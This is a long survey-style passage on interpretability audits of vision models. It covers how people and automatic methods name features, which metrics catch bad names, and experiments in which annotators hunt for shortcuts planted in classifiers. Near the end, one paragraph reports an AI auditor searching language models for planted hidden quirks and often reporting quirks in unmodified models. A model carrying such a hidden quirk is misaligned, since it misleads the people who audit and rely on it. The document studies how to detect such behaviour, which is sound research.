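Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that made a model's features easier to name. The most successful predictor was locality, meaning how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. They measured it on heatmaps with $n$ pixels and values $x$ as

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

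where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 0 if every pixel is equally hot and 1 if all the heat is on one pixel. Across the six models, average locality had a correlation of 0.99 with plausibility, 0.82 with agreement and 0.91 with pointing. The explanation seems natural. If a heatmap picks out a wheel, the annotator has something to name, whereas a heatmap that covers half the scene leaves the annotator guessing what the active areas share.

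The scoring could explain part of the link with plausibility, because a small crop may contain all of a local feature but only part of a diffuse one. This is probably not the main reason, since the models kept nearly the same order when CLIP judged the full photographs. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, also scored above DINOv2 on pointing and agreement.

Models also did better if they judged broad similarities as people do, for instance whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one set of human judgments, this agreement correlated at 0.84 or 0.85 with all three measures. On a second set, the correlation was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Agreement with people about finer distinctions, such as those between species of butterfly, did not predict how well people named or located a model's features. Accuracy at classifying images, dividing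 them into regions or grouping the parts of an object did not predict this either.

Colin and colleagues calculated more than thirty of these correlations, each from six models. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two would look significant by chance. Only the correlation between locality and plausibility is strong enough to stay significant after a strict correction for that many tests. The researchers also note that locality and human-like similarity may occur together, so six models are not enough to tell which matters. Auditors can still treat names for features with low locality (diffuse heatmaps) as less certain.

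All these results concern features from sparse autoencoders. An earlier comparison, by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, suggests that single units would have been harder to name. They compared units with dictionary features, which are directions in the space of activations that a method learns from data. Instead of a sparse autoencoder, they used non-negative matrix factorization. It approximates a table of activations $A$, with one row per image, by a product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

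$$\min_{Z\ge 0,\; D\ge 0} \lVert A - ZD^\top\rVert_F$$

Each column of $D$ is a dictionary feature, and $Z$ records how strongly each image activates it. The norm measures the total squared error.

For each of 80 units per model, they took the 300 photographs that activated the unit most, learned ten dictionary features from the whole layer's activations, and kept the feature that was most often the strongest. People then took a forced-choice test with reference photographs for either units or dictionary features. The results cover 392 people, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals.

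| Test | Single units | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual weak references | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| ResNet-50, matched weak references | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| VGG16, matched weak references | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% |

The matched references were meant to stop people from answering by elimination. If the strongly activating photographs showed monkeys, for example, the weakly activating ones would also show monkeys or related animals. With this change, the advantage of dictionary features for ResNet-50 grew from about five points to about nine. Elimination may therefore have helped people more with units than with dictionary features, since a unit's strongly activating photographs often have less in common. The researchers looked through the trials and judged that matching had only partly solved the problem.

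The dictionary features were easier for people to understand than the units they replaced, and they affected the model's answers at least as much. The difference in ease was larger in deeper layers, where an auditor would normally look. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar result for AlexNet, whose single neurons were less interpretable than the directions along which its activations vary most.

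Participants in the 2024 experiments did not write names, so the experiments show only that people find it easier to see what a dictionary feature's photographs have in common. People need to see this to name a feature well, but seeing it more easily may also make them more confident in a poor name.

### Measuring overconfidence directly

To measure overconfidence, a researcher needs two numbers on the same scale: how often annotators expect their names to be right, and how often they are right. Suppose annotators state a probability $c_i$ that name $i$ will pass a particular test, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Then

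$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

For example, annotators might write 50 names and say they are 90% sure of each. If 32 pass the test, the pass rate is 64%, and the annotators are overconfident by 26 percentage points.

With so few names, the gap is only a rough estimate. Treating the names as independent, the 95% margin of error for the pass rate is

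$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{50}} \approx 0.13$$

so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 39 points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 350 names, and more if a few annotators wrote most of them, because one person's mistakes tend to resemble one another.

The gap and the correlation that Colin and colleagues measured are different things. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the annotators were 95% sure of 25 of the names and 85% sure of the other 25:

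| Stated confidence | Names | Passed | Pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 20 | 80% | 15 points |
| 85% | 25 | 12 | 48% | 37 points |
| Average: 90% | 50 | 32 | 64% | 26 points |

These annotators know quite well which of their names are better, but they are overconfident about both groups. Conversely, if people gave every name a 64% chance of passing and 64% passed, they would not be overconfident, but their ratings would be useless for picking out the bad names. A weak correlation like the 0.34 in the 2026 study is therefore compatible with overconfidence, underconfidence or neither.

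A rating from 1 to 5 cannot replace a stated probability, because nobody knows what probability a participant means by it. DINOv2's average of 3.68 is 74% of the maximum but 67% of the way from the lowest rating to the highest, and participants may not have had either conversion in mind when they chose a rating. Plausibility and agreement also have no natural pass mark, so the study lacks both numbers needed to calculate overconfidence.

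The amount of overconfidence also depends on the test. If a stricter test passed only 24 of the 50 names, the same annotators would be overconfident by 42 points. An annotator who writes "dog" may be confident only that dogs activate the feature, not that other furry things don't. Researchers should therefore explain the test before asking for probabilities. For instance, they could ask how likely it is that a stranger could use the name to predict the feature's response to new photographs.

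The same design could show whether synthetic images cause overconfidence. One group would name features from photographs alone, and another would name the same features from photographs and synthetic images. If the synthetic images raised stated confidence by more than they raised the pass rate, they would have made the annotators more overconfident. The experiment would have to be large, because with 50 names in each group and pass rates near 64%, the difference between the pass rates would have a margin of error of about 19 points.

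## Scoring a name on images the annotator has not seen

People's confidence in a name is only weakly related to its quality, so an auditor needs a check that does not depend on confidence. One option is to treat the name as a prediction about which images activate the feature. A feature named "bird feeder" should activate on images that contain a bird feeder and not on other images.

To test the prediction, the auditor collects images that the annotator did not see while writing the name. These images should span the feature's whole activation range, because people who understand the images that activate a unit most strongly often fail on images that activate it slightly less. People or a model then mark which images contain the named thing, without access to the activations, and the auditor compares the marks with the activations.

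### A name that fits only the top images

Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 images, meaning that its activation is above a chosen threshold. The 20 images that activate it most all show a bird feeder, so the annotator names it "bird feeder". Someone then looks through all 10,000 images and finds feeders in 90 of them. The feature fires on 45 of those 90.

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
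|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder in the image | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| No feeder | 55 | 9,855 | 9,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of images with the named thing that make the feature fire. Recall is the share of firing images that contain the named thing. Oikarinen and colleagues define them this way round in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* because the name is the prediction and the activation is the outcome. F1 combines the two and is low if either of them is low:

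$$P = \frac{45}{90} = 0.50, \qquad R = \frac{45}{100} = 0.45, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \approx 0.47$$

The name fits all of the top 20 images, but anyone who relied on it would expect the feature to fire on 45 images where it doesn't and miss 55 where it does. The errors can also suggest a better name. Suppose the 45 feeders that make the feature fire are red, the 45 that don't are clear glass, and the 55 firing images without a feeder show red buckets and toys. The feature then probably responds to red plastic, and an auditor who reported feeders as a shortcut would be warning people about the wrong thing.

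F1 depends on where the auditor sets the threshold for firing. The correlation between the marks and the activations doesn't require a threshold, because it uses the raw activation values.

### Scores that cannot detect a bad name

When raters see only the images that activate a unit most and judge whether the name fits, their ratings measure only recall. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 scores to find out which ones can detect a name that is too narrow or too broad.

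Both tests start from the list of images that contain a unit's correct concept. The missing labels test deletes half of the list at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random images until the list is twice as long, which imitates a name that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues required the score to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. They ran the tests on units from eight sets of vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

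A perfect name for the feature in the example would apply to exactly the 100 images that make it fire. If the name applied to only half of these images, recall would fall to 0.5, and if it applied to all of them plus 100 others, precision would fall to 0.5. In each case the other measure would stay at 1 and F1 would fall to 0.67. The table shows how often some of the scores fell for real units.

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
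|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Difference in average activation with and without the named thing | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random images | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all images | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five of the 18 measures passed every test: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap measure that La Rosa and colleagues used, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because units fire on few images and concepts appear in few. Accuracy, for example, is the share of images for which the name correctly predicts whether the unit fires. "Bird feeder" is right for 9,900 of the 10,000 images in the example, an accuracy of 99%, but a name for something that appears in none of the images would score the same.

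The correlation computed on a mixture of strongest and random images deserves particular attention, because researchers often use this mixture to save money. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 images from the top 0.2% and 25 at random. In the feeder example, a random image has a 0.45% chance of showing a feeder that does not make the feature fire. The chance that 25 random images include even one is

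$$1 - (1-0.0045)^{25} \approx 0.11$$

so about nine times out of ten the check would give no hint that the name is too broad.

Deleting or adding labels at random only roughly imitates a bad name, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories and got almost the same results. They also scored right and wrong names for units whose function they knew, such as a classifier's output units, and measured how reliably each score ranked the right names above the wrong ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for recall and 0.66 for correlation on strongest and random images.

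### Choosing which images to label

Computing a correlation over a full dataset is expensive if people have to mark the images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk cost $0.004 per image, so having three workers mark each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would cost $600 for a single name. A small random sample is cheap but almost useless for rare things. In the feeder example, 200 random images would contain about two feeders.

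Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, solved this with importance sampling, which means picking informative images more often and then giving each of them less weight. An image tells the researcher most about the correlation if it activates the unit strongly and contains the named thing. Nobody knows in advance which images contain it, so they used SigLIP's guess. Let $\bar a_i$ be the unit's activation on image $i$ and $\bar s_i$ SigLIP's estimate that the named thing is present, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They drew images with probability

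$$q_i \propto |\bar a_i\,\bar s_i + \epsilon|$$

where the small constant $\epsilon = 0.001$ gives every image some chance of selection. If $\bar c_i$ is the raters' verdict, rescaled in the same way, the estimated correlation from a sample $S$ of the $N$ images is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1/N}{q_i}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

An image that was 50 times as likely to be sampled as under random selection therefore counts one fiftieth as much. This method needed about a thirtieth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy. Choosing images by activation alone also helped a good deal, which matters for cues that SigLIP might not recognize.

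A second problem is that raters' false positives can far outnumber the images they mark correctly. Oikarinen and colleagues found that workers were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, one rater checking the example's 10,000 images would correctly mark about 78 of the 90 with feeders, but would also mark about 1,290 that have none.

Instead of taking a majority vote, the researchers calculated how likely the named thing was to be present, given the votes and a starting probability $\pi$. If $k$ of $m$ raters say yes and each errs with probability $\eta$, then

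$$\Pr(\text{present}) = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

With $\eta = 0.13$ and a starting probability of 1%, two "yes" votes raise the probability to only 31%. If SigLIP's estimate gives a starting probability of 50%, the same two votes raise it to 98%. Using SigLIP's estimates as starting probabilities cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by another factor of about five.

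Together, the two savings cut the cost by a factor of 150. Using two raters and 90 images cost $0.72 per name, or $720 for the 1,000 names in the main study. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that the older approach would have cost $108,000 for the same accuracy. Having three people mark every image for every name would have cost $600,000.

The researchers expected a typical error of 12% to 16% of the true correlation. They based this on a trial with five ResNet-50 units that had clear names such as "lizard". Raters would probably make more mistakes with a name like "long, thin objects", which would make the estimates worse.

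### Five automatic methods compared

All 1,000 names in the main study came from automatic methods. Oikarinen and colleagues picked 100 random units from a late layer of each of two ImageNet classifiers, and tested five methods on them:

- Linear Explanations looks for the concept whose presence, as judged by SigLIP, best predicts the unit's activations over their full range.
- CLIP-Dissect matches a unit to a concept from a list with the help of CLIP.
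- INVERT chooses among the labels that come with a dataset.
- Describe-and-Dissect has language models describe the images that activate the unit most.
- MAIA is a language-model agent that studies strongly activating images and can also generate or edit images to test its ideas.

The table gives the average correlation between the marks and the activations. The first two columns of figures use a starting probability of 1% for every image, so only people's votes affect the marks. The last column also includes scores that used SigLIP's starting probabilities. Margins are one standard error.

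| Method | ResNet-50, people's votes | ViT-B/16, people's votes | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 ± 0.011 | 0.151 ± 0.018 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 ± 0.013 | 0.123 ± 0.016 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 ± 0.013 | 0.094 ± 0.017 | 0.124 |
| INVERT | 0.126 ± 0.009 | 0.077 ± 0.016 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 ± 0.013 | 0.067 ± 0.015 | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations came first for both models. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that, of the five methods, only Linear Explanations was designed to fit the full activation range. However, it uses SigLIP to choose names, and SigLIP's starting probabilities also influenced half of the scores in the overall average. When only people's votes counted, it led the second-best method by two or three hundredths, not much more than the uncertainty in the difference.

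The correlations are low even for the best-scoring method, partly because each name in this comparison was limited to one concept, while many units respond to several. In an automatic version of the test, a variant of Linear Explanations that used class labels scored 0.18 for ResNet-50 with one concept per unit and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts. An auditor who insists on a single short name may therefore have to accept a poor fit.

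The comparison included no names written by people. The closest method was MILAN, which was trained on people's descriptions of the images that most strongly activate each unit. It came last of eight methods in the automatic test, scoring 0.09 for ResNet-50 and 0.02 for ViT-B/16. People might score higher, because MILAN uses a small, older language model and was designed for units that produce a grid of activations, unlike the ones tested in ViT-B/16.

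### Letting a model mark the images

The automatic test replaced the raters with SigLIP, and Oikarinen and colleagues report that it ranked the five methods in much the same order as people did. The order was identical for ViT-B/16. For ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect ranked fourth with SigLIP but second with human raters, so an automatic check may undervalue some names written by language models.

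In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) had a model mark the exact region of each image that shows a concept. They then named each unit separately for five activation ranges, as La Rosa and colleagues had done with regions marked by people. For 512 units of a scene classifier, they compared these names with names based on regions people had marked in the same photographs. The two sets shared 86% of their concepts in the weakest range but only 56% in the strongest.

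Some of the disagreements are harmless, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others come from mistakes, as when the model marked vertical tanks as arcade machines. The names fitted the activations about equally well whether people or the model marked the images, with an average overlap of 0.07 for people's marks and 0.08 for the model's in the strongest range. An auditor therefore can't decide which name to believe from the score alone, and someone has to look at the images where the marks differ.

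La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate names against images of the regions that activated a unit. For a classifier of bird species, one of the competing methods had few relevant words in its vocabulary and tended to produce general names such as "bird" or "animal". These names scored 3.83 out of 5 for matching the images, compared with 3.32 for more specific names. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that non-experts find it hard to mark down a label like "bird". When people rated relevance to the classifier's task instead, the general names scored 2.59 and the specific ones 4.30. Match ratings can therefore favor names that are too general, a weakness the extra labels test also finds in recall.

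### Whether language models name features better

A language model can describe thousands of features without fatigue. But if it sees only the images that activate a feature most, it lacks the same information as a person who sees only those images. Showing a model only these images is still common practice. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a vision-language model receives the images that activate a unit most, with maps of where the unit is active. It then describes the unit and decides whether the unit responds to one thing or several.

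Oikarinen and colleagues were somewhat surprised that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did not beat simpler methods. They think that focusing on the images that activate a unit most strongly made the names too specific to cover weaker activations, and that the quality of the names varied more from unit to unit. They expect language models to do better with features from sparse autoencoders, whose most strongly activating images may be more representative. Naming 100 units with MAIA cost $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for ViT-B/16, about as much per name as having people check the name.

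*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that never sees an image. The model gets a list of scored concepts, which starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that suit the unit well and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds, it proposes a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model then makes a final attempt at a more general name, and the concept with the highest score is chosen. For one unit, the early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search ended at "weightlifting". Across the vision models tested, the language model supplied the chosen name for about a quarter of units, and the rest kept a class name from the starting list.

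Testing a name on images generated from it checks whether things that fit the name activate the feature, but not whether other things do too. If the name is "feeder", the images could show that many feeders fail to activate the feature, but not that red buckets activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that tests on generated images are therefore biased towards names that are too specific, because they don't include images of all the other things that might activate the unit. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a method that checks a proposed name by generating images from it and measuring the activation, so the same caution applies.

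Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores in their main comparison do not pass both label tests, so they added the correlation with SigLIP's judgments over a whole dataset of photographs. LINE had the highest overall correlation at 0.047, followed by Describe-and-Dissect at 0.041, although Describe-and-Dissect did better on both models trained to recognize places. These values are much lower than those in the earlier automatic test, where CLIP-Dissect scored 0.19 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.033 here. The correlation evidently depends a lot on how it is calculated, so comparisons between studies mean little.

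The researchers also edited the named object out of some photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the corresponding unit's activation close to zero, but in other cases the editor failed to remove the object or damaged the picture. LINE did poorly on a feature related to graduation attire, partly because the class names on its starting scoreboard were unrelated to it. This limitation matters particularly for shortcut audits, because spurious cues often don't correspond to any class name.

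### Contrasting examples

Another remedy is to show the language model what does not activate the feature. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) pairs each strongly activating image with the most similar image, measured by CLIP, among those with below-average activation for that feature. If a feature responds to cartons and its strongest images show cats in cartons, the paired images will tend to show cats without cartons. A model given both sets can infer that the cats are irrelevant.

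In a test on 200 sparse autoencoder features, with three names requested for each, the 600 names included 529 distinct ones when contrasting images were used, compared with 390 without them. The contrasting images also improved the correlation between names and activations for all but one of the vision-language models tested, by as much as 18% for one of the largest.

They then used the pairs to choose among candidate names. Their method takes CLIP's vector for a strong image, $\phi^+$, and subtracts the part that it shares with the vector for its partner, $\phi^-$:

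$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\,\langle\phi^+,\phi^-\rangle\,\phi^-$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared part to remove. The method then sums the results, weighted by activation, and picks the name whose vector is closest to that sum. For one feature, other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider" because nearly all the top images showed spiders. This method chose "spider web", which activated the feature much more strongly.

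In a dermatology example that is closer to an audit, several methods named one feature "trichoscopic close-up", after the technique used to take the photographs. An auditor would probably call that cue spurious. But the contrasting images were taken with the same technique and did not activate the feature, so the technique alone does not explain the activation. The new method named the feature "longitudinal nail streaks", which a doctor might well want a classifier to detect.

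Subtraction can also remove too much. For a feature that responded to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in similar surroundings, so the method removed most of what was animal-like and chose "elephant tree", a plant. Halving $\gamma$ restored "African elephant". When Bouanani and colleagues measured correlation over ordinary photographs, Linear Explanations still scored highest, at 0.28, compared with 0.24 to 0.26 for their method. Contrasting examples help a namer find what distinguishes the images that activate a feature strongly, but the resulting name may not describe the feature's whole range of activation. No people judged the names in this study.

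The methods differ in how far they depend on the top of the range:

| Method | Evidence behind the name | Rests on the strongest images? |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN, Describe-and-Dissect, CLIP-Dissect | Strongest images | Yes |
| *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* | Captions for parts of five of the ten strongest images | Yes |
| MAIA | Strongest images, plus generated and edited ones | Largely |
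| Contrastive Semantic Projection | Strongest images and similar weak ones | Largely |
| LINE | Average activation on generated pictures | Indirectly, since the strongest response wins |
| Linear Explanations | Activations over the full range | No |
| La Rosa and Gilpin | Five activation ranges, named separately | No |

### People and a language model on the same features

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* directly compares people with a language model in a small test. Participants described two features in words, then predicted activations on ten new images. Gemma, an open-weight language model from Google, did the same task using captions instead of pictures. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations.

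| Feature | Gemma | People |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 ± 0.15 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 ± 0.31 |

The margins are standard deviations across participants. Gemma did better on both features, but this does not show that its names were better. Most people also wrote "branches" and "water", or something close, and the researchers found that people struggled with predicting the activations. A person who has the right name can still misjudge whether a patch of twigs produces a low or medium activation.

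Gemma's scores and people's scores had a correlation of 0.62 across 14 of the images. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be weak or very strong. The researchers probably raised the human average by dropping five of the 21 participants, whose descriptions of both features were missing or too vague. The ten test images were five strong ones and five random ones, a mix that often fails to reveal when a name is too broad.

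The feature was completely inactive in six of the images. Seven of the 16 remaining participants recognized all or nearly all of these as inactive, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others, which suggests that wording matters. Researchers could compare names more fairly by giving human and machine descriptions of the same features to a new group of raters, who would mark the same images without knowing whether a person or a machine had written each description.

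## Trying annotators on models with a known, planted shortcut

Even if a name fits a feature's activations, that doesn't show whether annotators have found the model's shortcuts. An auditor would like to know their hit rate, the share of the model's shortcuts that they report. The hit rate can't be calculated for a real model because nobody knows all of its shortcuts.

Researchers train a model to use a cue of their choice, then count how many participants find the cue without being told what it is. Denain and Steinhardt (2022) call such tests "counterauditing" in *Auditing Visualizations*. Participants should also judge clean models, which don't use the cue, because someone who reports a shortcut in every model would have a perfect hit rate. The false alarm rate is the share of clean models in which participants report a shortcut.

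### Rating a model without knowing what is wrong

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The planted cues in the project were a text tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and did not warn the other.

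Participants saw either only the model's predictions or one of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for how strongly chosen concepts affected a class, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. The table shows the median ratings.

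| What participants saw | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Planted cue, no warning | Planted cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked for people without a warning, since none led them to clearly reject the models with a planted cue. Among people who were warned, only those who saw concept scores clearly rejected these models. Concept scores cover only concepts that someone has chosen in advance, so people can use them to confirm that a model relies on a hospital tag only if they already suspect it.

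"Ineffective" is a little strong for these results. People who had no warning rated the models with a planted cue at 3 if they had explanations and 4 if they had only predictions, and the study reports these differences as significant. But people who saw influential training images were just as doubtful about clean models, so their caution had little to do with the cue.

The ratings also don't show what share of people found the cue. The study reports medians, not how many people named the cue in their reasons, and someone can find a cue and still recommend the model. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

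*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply from the same year (2022), is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. But even if an explanation contains a trace of the cue, a person still has to notice it.

### Picking the cue from a list

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested synthetic images more directly. They planted twelve cues in a ResNet-50, each pushing the model towards a particular wrong answer. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face; four were visual styles, such as wood grain; and four were everyday objects. For example, a fork in the picture could make the model answer "cicada".

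The researchers surveyed 1,000 paid contractors in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. Eight methods synthesized images, while the ninth selected patches of real photographs that fooled the model. For each cue, participants tried to pick the cue from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

People averaged no more than 50% correct with any single method. A follow-up, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), put the best method at 49%. If people who didn't recognize the cue guessed at random, with a one-in-eight chance of being right, then people recognized the cue in about $(0.49 - 0.125)/0.875 \approx 42\%$ of cases. Combining all the methods did slightly better than any one of them, but not significantly. No method was generally successful for the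 styles.

The best methods searched for patches that would fool the model when pasted into other pictures. Most versions of standard feature visualization did worse. One version closely resembled an audit of individual units. The researchers doubled the activation of each unit in the layer before the output, chose the ten units that most raised the output for the relevant class, and made a synthetic image for each. These images helped people less than images made for the class output itself. The researchers suggest that the model recognizes a cue through several units together, and that many of the selected units respond to things unrelated to the cue.

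Giving people eight options to choose from may also have made some methods look better than they were. Casper and colleagues suspect that people sometimes chose correctly because meaningless noise happened to look more like the right option than the others. Every question concerned a model with a planted shortcut, so the experiment can't measure how often people would report a shortcut in a model that has none.

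### Recognizing a cue and discovering one

The contractors only had to recognize the fork among eight options. Discovering a cue that nobody suspected is a different ability, because an annotator in a real audit first has to suspect that something is wrong and then think of forks without being offered the word.

The 2024 competition came closer to discovery, because five teams of specialists had to identify four secret cues without a list of options. They could use any method, and they knew that the cues existed and were natural objects. The cues were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and the teams got 15 of their 20 guesses right. Two teams found all four, and both had compared the altered model with a clean one. An auditor rarely has a clean model, since other models trained on the same photographs may well have learned the same shortcut.

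Participants can discover a cue only if the images they see contain some sign of it. Denain and Steinhardt checked this without human participants, using 24 deliberately abnormal models and 12 normal ones. For each model, they calculated

$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from the normal models' visualizations}}{\text{average distance among the normal models' visualizations}}$$

where the distance approximates how different two images look to people. They counted an abnormal model as detected if its score was higher than every normal model's. Four of the abnormal models had been trained on photographs with the number of the class printed in a corner of some or all of them. Synthetic images that tried to reproduce a layer's response to ordinary photographs revealed only one of these four, whereas one type of heatmap revealed all of them. Annotators who saw only the synthetic images would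 have had little to go on for the other three.

Two studies from 2025 used human participants but did not test whether they could discover a shortcut themselves. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues had 100 crowd workers rate automatically written reports on classifiers with and without a planted gender bias. The workers rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average, but the researchers had told them about the biases. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, computer science graduate students marked concepts as spurious in six debugging sessions. They had to sort the concepts they were shown, which is easier than thinking of a missing one.

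*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) tested discovery with an AI agent instead of human annotators. The agent generated and edited images to find the cues built into 130 models. Its descriptions were less accurate when the cue was unusual, as in an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men. The researchers suspect that the agent's prior expectations were part of the reason.

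They also built ten models with two cues each. When a model needed both cues, the agent found both in 80% of cases. When either cue was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped looking after finding one. Human annotators could easily make the same mistake, and an auditor who removed the first shortcut would leave the second in place.

### False alarms

Sixt and colleagues measured hits and false alarms in the same people. They trained a model to distinguish two kinds of abstract block animal that differed in leg position. The animals' colour and the shape of their blocks were planted cues, while background and posture carried no information about the class. Participants judged whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the model, and the analysis covers 192 of the 240 participants.

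One group saw pictures edited to change the model's answer, and another saw a plain grid of pictures sorted by that answer. A third group saw features that an algorithm had found inside the model, each illustrated by two rows of five pictures with the corresponding regions highlighted. The third group's material was the most similar to what annotators use to name features.

| What participants saw | Colour: correctly called relevant | Background: wrongly called relevant | Posture: wrongly called relevant |
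|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pictures | 82% | 21% | 29% |
| Sorted pictures | 59% | 4% | 30% |
| Features with highlighted regions | 32% | 81% | 68% |

People who saw the features did worse than guessing. They called the irrelevant background relevant far more often than they did the planted colour. Highlighting can't separate an animal's colour from its shape, since both are in the same place. The features were also only weakly correlated with the model's answer, so better features might have helped. *Sparks of Explainability* tested 1,150 people and included a scenario about detecting bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves. It also found that people were worse at predicting a model's answers with uninformative explanations than with none.

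A high hit rate doesn't guarantee a reliable list of shortcuts. If a share $r$ of the cues that annotators consider are real shortcuts, $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ is the false alarm rate, the share of reported shortcuts that are real is

$$\frac{rH}{rH + (1-r)F}$$

If one candidate shortcut in ten were real, 27% of the shortcuts annotators reported from edited pictures would be real, compared with 28% from sorted pictures. These figures use the hit rates for colour and the average false alarm rates for background and posture. Edited pictures would reveal more of the real shortcuts, but nearly three quarters of the reports would be false alarms with either method.

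Even when a model has a planted shortcut, the right answer for annotators can be debatable. Changing an animal's posture reversed the model's prediction just under 4% of the time, about as often as changing the shape of its blocks. Sixt and colleagues counted only the shape as relevant because it pushed the prediction in a consistent direction. Some people who called posture relevant may have noticed a real but inconsistent effect.

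Sometimes the explanation itself causes the false alarm by highlighting a tag that the model ignores. Adebayo and colleagues scored heatmaps by their similarity to an ideal one that marked only the planted tag, with 1 meaning identical. For the dog classifiers, heatmaps of the type used in the human study scored 0.76 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.73 for the model that ignored it. An annotator who saw the tag highlighted would have almost no way to tell the two models apart.

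AI auditors also raise false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from language models and either described a hidden quirk or concluded that there was none. When an unmodified model was questioned directly, the auditor correctly found no quirk only 8% of the time. With two other instructions to the model, it did so 49% and 53% of the time. These results concern text, and human annotators of images may be more careful, but the results show that an auditor can find planted quirks and still do badly on unmodified models.

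### Whether planted cues are easier to find

Planted cues are probably easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues note that models tend to learn planted associations very strongly. For each object cue, they relabelled about one training image in 1,500. In a dataset of 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, roughly 40% of the images labelled "cicada" would therefore have contained a fork. They also chose cues that the public would recognize easily. A fork looks out of place among cicadas, but an annotator might not think to mention something as ordinary as grass around a cow.

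But people can miss a cue that strongly affects the model. They missed the planted styles, which changed the model's answer 82% to 100% of the time. Four of the five teams found the secret chair, even though it changed the answer only 18% of the time. Natural shortcuts that involve lighting, blur or texture may therefore be just as hard to find as the planted styles, however much the model relies on them.

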